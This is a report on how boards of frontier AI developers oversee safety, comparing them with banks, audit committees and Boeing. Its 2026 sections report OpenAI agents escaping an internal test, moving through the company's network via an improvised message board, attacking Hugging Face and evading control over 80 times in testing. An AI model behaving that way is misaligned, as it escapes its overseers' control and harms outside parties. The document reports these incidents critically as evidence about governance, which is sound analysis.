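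OpenAI's later leaders describe Altman's dismissal as closer to a personnel dispute. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm blamed a breakdown in trust. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to PYMNTS, Bret Taylor, the board's current chair, said the review found that concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products were not the reason for the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

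Some independent evidence supports the view that honesty was the main issue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that, during the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views in conversations. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to the dismissal.

But honesty and safety are hard to separate here, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. The directors could have had a good safety reason to act even if they had no objection to any particular product.

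OpenAI's directors also handled Altman's removal badly. They gave no public examples of the conduct they objected to, did not prepare Microsoft, and chose an interim chief executive who did not support them. A fuller explanation might have won over some employees, but it would not have removed the staff's financial interest in Altman's return or Microsoft's offer of jobs, so a better-prepared board might still have lost.

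The 2023 OpenAI case is a poor guide to what would happen if a board tried to block a single model. A delayed launch would hurt employees much less than losing the chief executive and a share sale, and most of them would have little reason to resign over it. OpenAI's directors are not known to have tried to block a model in 2023. They could hardly have blocked ChatGPT, since by Toner's account they did not know about the launch in advance.

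### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI now has a board committee that can block a model's release without dismissing anyone. The company created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after its top executive on AI safety resigned and it effectively disbanded his team (Gulf News). Altman was one of the first members, so he was helping to oversee himself. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*).

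The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The company had first planned to remove the nonprofit's oversight, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025). Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could object, and they used that position to keep the nonprofit in control.

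The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). It controls the company through a special class of shares, regardless of the size of that stake. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's promises to the state. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and it can order safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board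 meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety.

That last right addresses part of Toner's complaint, because management can no longer inform the company's directors and leave the committee out. It helps less if management withholds information from both.

The memorandum also requires OpenAI's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, instead of balancing it against shareholders' interests. A director comparing $1 billion of extra profit with a small chance of catastrophe would have to ignore the profit. But almost every release is both a commercial and a safety decision, so much depends on who decides that the rule applies. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had urged the attorneys general to block the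 restructuring, still counted this rule and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

Another critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, but it is weak evidence of the nonprofit's control because it failed.

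### Who sits on both boards

The two boards have almost the same members. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. If all 11 vote and a simple majority decides, removing a company director takes six votes. The two directors who are not on the company's board would have to persuade at least four of the other nine to act against their own board.

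The same majority could weaken the safety committee, whose authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The memorandum requires only that the Foundation notify California before making a material change. Bonta could then go to court, which is a real deterrent, but the committee could not block the change itself.

*OpenAI Report Card* also lists business ties that could affect directors' judgement. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's commercial partners. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's own board judge who qualifies.

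The second outsider, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, weeks before the deadline. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at CAISI, and he is unusually well qualified to question test results. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

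### What the committee knew and did in 2026

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the committee's first major public test. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which was little use here because the agents escaped during an internal test, and the more capable of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI (2026). The committee would have had to use its vaguer authority to order safeguards during development.

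OpenAI's board would also have had to know that something was wrong. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Since even the responsible executives did not know about the message board, the directors probably didn't either.

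OpenAI said on 21 July that its review of the attack was taking place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their drawbacks for research, and promised to present the completed review to it. OpenAI did not say when the committee first heard of the attack, what the committee asked for, or whether it ordered anything.

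A committee of part-time directors could not have stepped in during an attack that lasted two and a half days, but it could have set rules beforehand, such as banning tests of hacking ability without monitoring. In August OpenAI adopted a similar rule for the most serious alerts. Its safety, security and research teams must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is not publicly known whether the rule came from the committee or from management.

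The same is true of two larger decisions that followed. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). Its framework had committed it to pausing after a finding like the one it made on 7 August about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI described the pause as the company's own decision and did not mention the committee or the board.

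In late September, OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not passed the company's checks on safety and alignment, some of which measured honesty (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the public explanation, saying OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The committee may have insisted on the cancellation, or management may have made the decision before the committee had to intervene.

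The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch. If so, it must have allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, in early September, about a month after the finding that led to the pause. It may have had excellent evidence that new safeguards had solved the problem. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

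### The attorneys general as a check on the board

Someone outside the company has to notice if the directors neglect their duties. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A public official can therefore defend OpenAI's mission, whereas at an ordinary public benefit corporation only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests.

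California's agreement with OpenAI provides for quarterly meetings with senior managers and twice-yearly meetings with some of the Foundation's directors. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media that she expected the new safety expert on the board to report any issues immediately, and that she would sue if she had to.

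California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued first, bringing a case on 16 November 2026 against both OpenAI and its Foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company's safety. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

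California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, the attorney general did not get the facts he needed from regular meetings with management, even though OpenAI had agreed to give him timely information about its operations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

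The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the 2025 memorandum. A trial could still show what the safety committee knew, because the state could ask for its minutes.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, elects a majority of the company's board. The trustees come from outside the company and may not directly hold its stock. They cannot stop a release themselves, but they can elect directors who would, and those directors could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, if he refused to comply.

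When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it set out how the trust would share power with the founders. Fortune reported that month that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

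This protects a cautious board from impatient shareholders much better than an ordinary listing would, but not from employees, and OpenAI's employees did more than anyone else to defeat its directors in 2023. Amodei, whom the board may need to overrule, is also one of the seven founders and so shares in the controlling vote.

The trust's power has no end date, but in 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' share counts in such a vote, the founders could block any attempt to weaken the trust. They would also have a large part of the votes needed to weaken it themselves.

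The trustees' access to information is harder to judge. They depend largely on what management and the directors tell them, unless they use their power to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. That could be a serious limitation, because the company overlooked its own unfiltered models for almost a year.

Anthropic's board has probably made at least one important safety decision. The company's earlier safety policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust, so the directors presumably approved the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the promise to keep risks acceptable whatever rivals did. There may have been good reasons for the change, but it loosened a limit on management, and there is no comparable public case of the directors or trustees imposing one.

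### Companies under a founder or a parent

Google DeepMind has no independent board. Before 2021 it spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent Alphabet, can stop a DeepMind release over the objections of the lab's head, Demis Hassabis. If Pichai wanted a release, someone would have to overrule him to stop it.

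Alphabet's directors have that power. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes, and since neither is chief executive, they could support the directors against Pichai. They could also replace directors they found too cautious. Brin has returned to work on Google's AI models, so he may not be impartial about whether to delay one.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would be on both sides of such a dispute, because he is the controlling shareholder, chief executive and chair of the board. In 2019, outside shareholders cast roughly two thirds of their votes for an independent chair, but the proposal failed. Zuckerberg can replace directors who vote against him, so their most effective response may be an embarrassing public resignation.

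Elon Musk has similar control of xAI. He founded it as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Musk also controls SpaceX, whose directors oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI. The board committees that Musk and Zuckerberg agreed to in the White House Accord may bring them bad news, but the committees can't make either chief executive act on it, because he can replace their members.

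The table puts the same three questions to each company.

| Developer | Who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes? | Would they know in time? | Have they ever done so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's safety committee | Its chair has strong rights to information, but staff missed or dismissed the warnings of 2026 | No public case |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Unclear; the trust can demand an outside review | No public case |
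| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board, if the founders allow it | Not public | No public case |
| Meta | The board in law, nobody for long in practice | Not public | No public case |
| xAI | The board in law, nobody for long in practice | Not public | No public case |

The last column may be unfair to the boards. A committee known to be strict may never need to refuse, because managers will not bring it a model it would reject. Outsiders could not tell from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra whether managers feared the committee or had never thought about it.

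OpenAI could settle this for its own committee fairly easily. It has already promised California an annual public report on progress towards its mission, and that report could include how many models the committee reviewed, how many it delayed or changed, and how long after each serious incident its members learned of it. These figures would be of little use to a thief or a competitor. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the figures would let people judge his committee that way too.

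## Do stronger boards prevent disasters in other industries?

There is too little public information about AI companies to show whether a stricter board makes disasters less likely. Banks offer much more evidence. They have had chief risk officers and board risk committees for decades, the financial crisis of 2007–08 tested all the banks at once, and a US law later required some of them to adopt both. Outside banking, researchers have compared companies that had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. A court case about the 737 MAX describes in detail how little Boeing's board did to monitor safety before two fatal crashes.

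### Powerful risk officers and independent directors

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) reports the most encouraging result. It covers 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007, and scores each on six features. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether it included an independent director with finance experience, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

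The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. The average loss on those worst days was 4.7%, so even the largest estimated reduction would only lower it to about 4.1%, which is useful but far from preventing a disaster.

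Having a risk officer was not enough. By 2008 every bank in the sample had one, up from 40% in 1994. But over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time, and more than two thirds of the time no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) seem to have found the opposite in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*. They examined 296 large banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries. These companies' shares lost an average of 29% between January 2007 and September 2008. Companies whose share of independent directors was 10 percentage points higher had returns about four points lower, after allowing for size, debt, industry and country.

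Erkens and colleagues found that more independent boards had raised more money during the crisis by selling new shares. They found no sign that independent directors had pushed managers to take more risk before the crisis, which was another possible explanation for the poor returns. Selling shares at very low prices hurts existing shareholders, but it makes a bank less likely to fail. When a company announced such a sale, its shares fell about 2.3% relative to the market, and the cost of insuring its debt against default also fell. When the researchers left out the 57 companies that had raised capital, the link between board independence and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

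"Worse" therefore meant worse for shareholders. The independent boards accepted a loss to them that made lenders safer, which is close to what the public would want from an AI company's board.

The two studies also measured different qualities. Erkens and colleagues counted directors as independent if they were not full-time employees, so a highly independent board could easily know very little about mortgage securities. Ellul and Yerramilli measured whether people who understood risk had standing inside the bank.

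Independence from managers does not make directors cautious either, because shareholders may want more risk than managers do. A manager whose career depends on one bank has more to lose if it fails than an investment fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies. Erkens and colleagues found that companies with more institutional shareholders, such as mutual funds and pension plans, took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it.

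### When the law required risk committees

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. This allowed a better test, because some banks adopted these arrangements only when the law required them to.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed at banks that already met the law's requirements and at banks that did not. It also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the paper found no evidence that the committees or risk officers caused the fall.

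*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' summary of their finished study, reports 120 versions of the analysis, using different methods and measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a significant reduction in about 2.5% of tests, so the 3% is little evidence of a real reduction.

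Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no evidence that banks with a risk committee took less risk in the crisis, or that banks took less risk after adding one. They think this is to be expected from a committee that serves shareholders. Its job is to make sure the board can trust the bank's risk figures, and a board that trusts them may allow more risk.

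Suppose a bank's directors never want to risk losing more than $125 million in a day. If management's estimate of the possible loss could be wrong by $25 million, they should limit the estimated loss to $100 million. If a risk committee reduces the possible error to $10 million, they can raise the limit to $115 million. The bank then takes more risk because the committee did its work well.

An AI company's board could reason the same way. Better tests might convince directors that a model is safe enough to release earlier, or with fewer safeguards. That may be the right decision, but it means a good committee will not necessarily make a company more cautious unless someone has also set a limit on acceptable risk.

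These results contradict Ellul and Yerramilli less than they seem to. A bank forced to create a committee can fill it with directors who lack expertise and give its risk officer no influence. The Dodd-Frank studies mainly tested whether the committee or officer existed, while the earlier study also measured their expertise and standing. The banks that adopted these measures voluntarily may also have been those with the most to gain. But legislators can require a committee much more easily than they can make a chief executive listen to it, so the Dodd-Frank studies are the better guide to what an AI law would achieve.

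### Audit committees and false accounts

The White House Accord's four layers closely resemble the system listed American companies use to check their accounts, in which a board's audit committee oversees the outside auditor. Research on that system gives some reason to think such committees help, provided their members understand the subject.

Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters (2004) compared 88 companies that had to correct their annual accounts in the 1990s with 88 similar companies that did not. Corrections were less common where the audit committee was independent, met regularly or included a financial expert. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005) made a similar comparison with 159 companies that corrected their reported earnings in 2000 and 2001. They found that the independence of the board and audit committee made no difference, but that corrections were less likely if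 an independent director had financial expertise and more likely if the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

The two studies' findings differ on independence but are consistent on expertise, as the research on banks would suggest. Neither study proves that experts prevented the errors, because a company with honest managers may find it easier to recruit experts.

Giving an existing audit committee responsibility for AI safety would take few extra resources, but the committee could then do both jobs less well. A 2021 study by Ashraf, Choudhary and Jaggi, cited by Stulz and colleagues, found that audit committees with heavy responsibility for other risks seemed to do their traditional work less well.

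### Boeing's missing safety committee

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019 and killed 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings.

Shareholders accused Boeing's directors of breaching their duty of oversight. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed. Almost all of the directors came from outside the company's management, so a count of independent directors would have made the board look strong.

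Boeing's board had an audit committee that dealt with risk in general, but the complaint alleged that it focused on financial risk. No committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board did not regularly set aside time to discuss it. Managers did not have to report on safety at set intervals, and the directors had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. In its defence, Boeing pointed to its dealings with the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which had certified the aircraft. As in the Blue Bell ice cream case, the court did not accept this as a substitute for monitoring by the board.

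The shareholders also alleged that the board had responded poorly to the first crash. Directors held their first call about it almost four weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay an internal investigation until the official ones had finished. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened the next month. The court accepted that the first crash was a warning and that the directors could be liable for ignoring it.

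At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that well-supported allegations are true. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no trial tested the claims. A safety committee might also not have found the fault in MCAS before the first crash, because some of Boeing's engineers had misjudged how pilots would react to it. The case for a committee is stronger after that crash, when directors who understood aircraft could have asked whether the MAX should keep flying.

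Before the court ruled, Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019 and split the roles of chair and chief executive that autumn. Under the settlement, the company also agreed to add a director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees.

In January 2024, more than four years after the committee began work, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, though nobody died. The following month, experts convened by the FAA reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing now had the committee it had lacked in 2018, but knowledge from the factory floor was still not reliably reaching the company's leaders.

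BP already had a board committee for safety, ethics and the environment when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in 2010. After an earlier explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP had also appointed an outside expert to report to the board on safety, but the expert monitored refineries, not offshore drilling. An AI company could make the same mistake if its committee reviewed only public releases while its riskiest experiments took place internally.

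### Why good boards are hard to credit

Companies choose their own boards, so a cautious company may have both a powerful risk officer and few losses, even if the officer didn't cause the low losses. Ellul and Yerramilli checked for this problem and found that banks that did badly in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and did not improve it more than other banks did, which suggests that banks have lasting habits of caution or recklessness. The researchers tried to account for these habits by comparing each bank with itself over time, but a bank can become more careful and promote its risk officer in the same year.

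Companies may reform their boards after accidents, as Boeing did when it added a safety committee. A researcher comparing aircraft makers in 2020 might therefore have concluded that safety committees are associated with more crashes. A useful study has to record what the board looked like before the accident.

Disasters are also too rare for most comparisons to work. If half of 1,000 similar companies had better boards that cut the annual chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, one would expect five disasters over ten years in the ordinary group and two or three in the other. But there would be a 23% chance that the companies with better boards had at least as many disasters as the rest, by luck alone. With only a handful of frontier developers, this kind of comparison would have almost no chance of detecting the effect of board reform, even if it halved the risk.

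Researchers therefore study more frequent events, such as bad trading days or corrected accounts. For AI, they might measure how often agents escape their test environments, or how long a serious warning takes to reach the board. These measures would show whether oversight was improving, but a company could improve on both and still misjudge a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

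The bank studies apply poorly to AI in some respects. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as losses to a bank's own shareholders, who have good reason to want a competent risk officer. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. It is more relevant to that problem that independent bank boards were willing to raise capital at their shareholders' expense. However, those directors were trying to save their own companies, and an AI developer might survive a decision that was disastrous for everyone else.

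AI also lacks an agreed measure of extreme risk. Stulz and colleagues note that even banks have no rulebook for risk figures comparable to their accounting rules. But a bank can estimate each day how much it might lose the next day, then compare the estimate with what happens. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 has no such record, so its risk committee can check whether the tests were thorough but not whether the estimate is accurate.

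Founder control, as at Meta and xAI, probably makes board reforms less effective than they would be at an ordinary bank. Ellul and Yerramilli found weaker risk management at banks with longer-serving chief executives, and Agrawal and Chadha's finding about founding families also supports this view.

Bank risk committees also have support from regulators. Stulz and colleagues interviewed 14 chairs of risk committees and found that regulatory matters took up much of their time, and that many dealt directly with bank supervisors. A chair worried about a bank can get help from an official with power over it. Frontier developers have no equivalent federal supervisor, so a worried director has fewer people to ask for help.

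Boeing is a closer comparison to AI developers. It depended on a few very complicated products and was under pressure from a rival, Airbus, which had put a more efficient aircraft on sale first. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and AI developers similarly run most of the safety tests on their own models. Some staff at Boeing, and at OpenAI in 2026, saw warning signs that did not reach the people who could have acted on them.

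An AI board has an easier task than a bank's in one respect. Traders can change a bank's exposure within minutes, perhaps too quickly for any risk officer to follow. Developers plan a large training run or a model's release months ahead, so directors have time to ask for evidence and refuse. Erkens and colleagues cite an older argument that independent directors matter little from day to day and mainly in rare decisions and crises. A release decision fits that description, but an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 does not.
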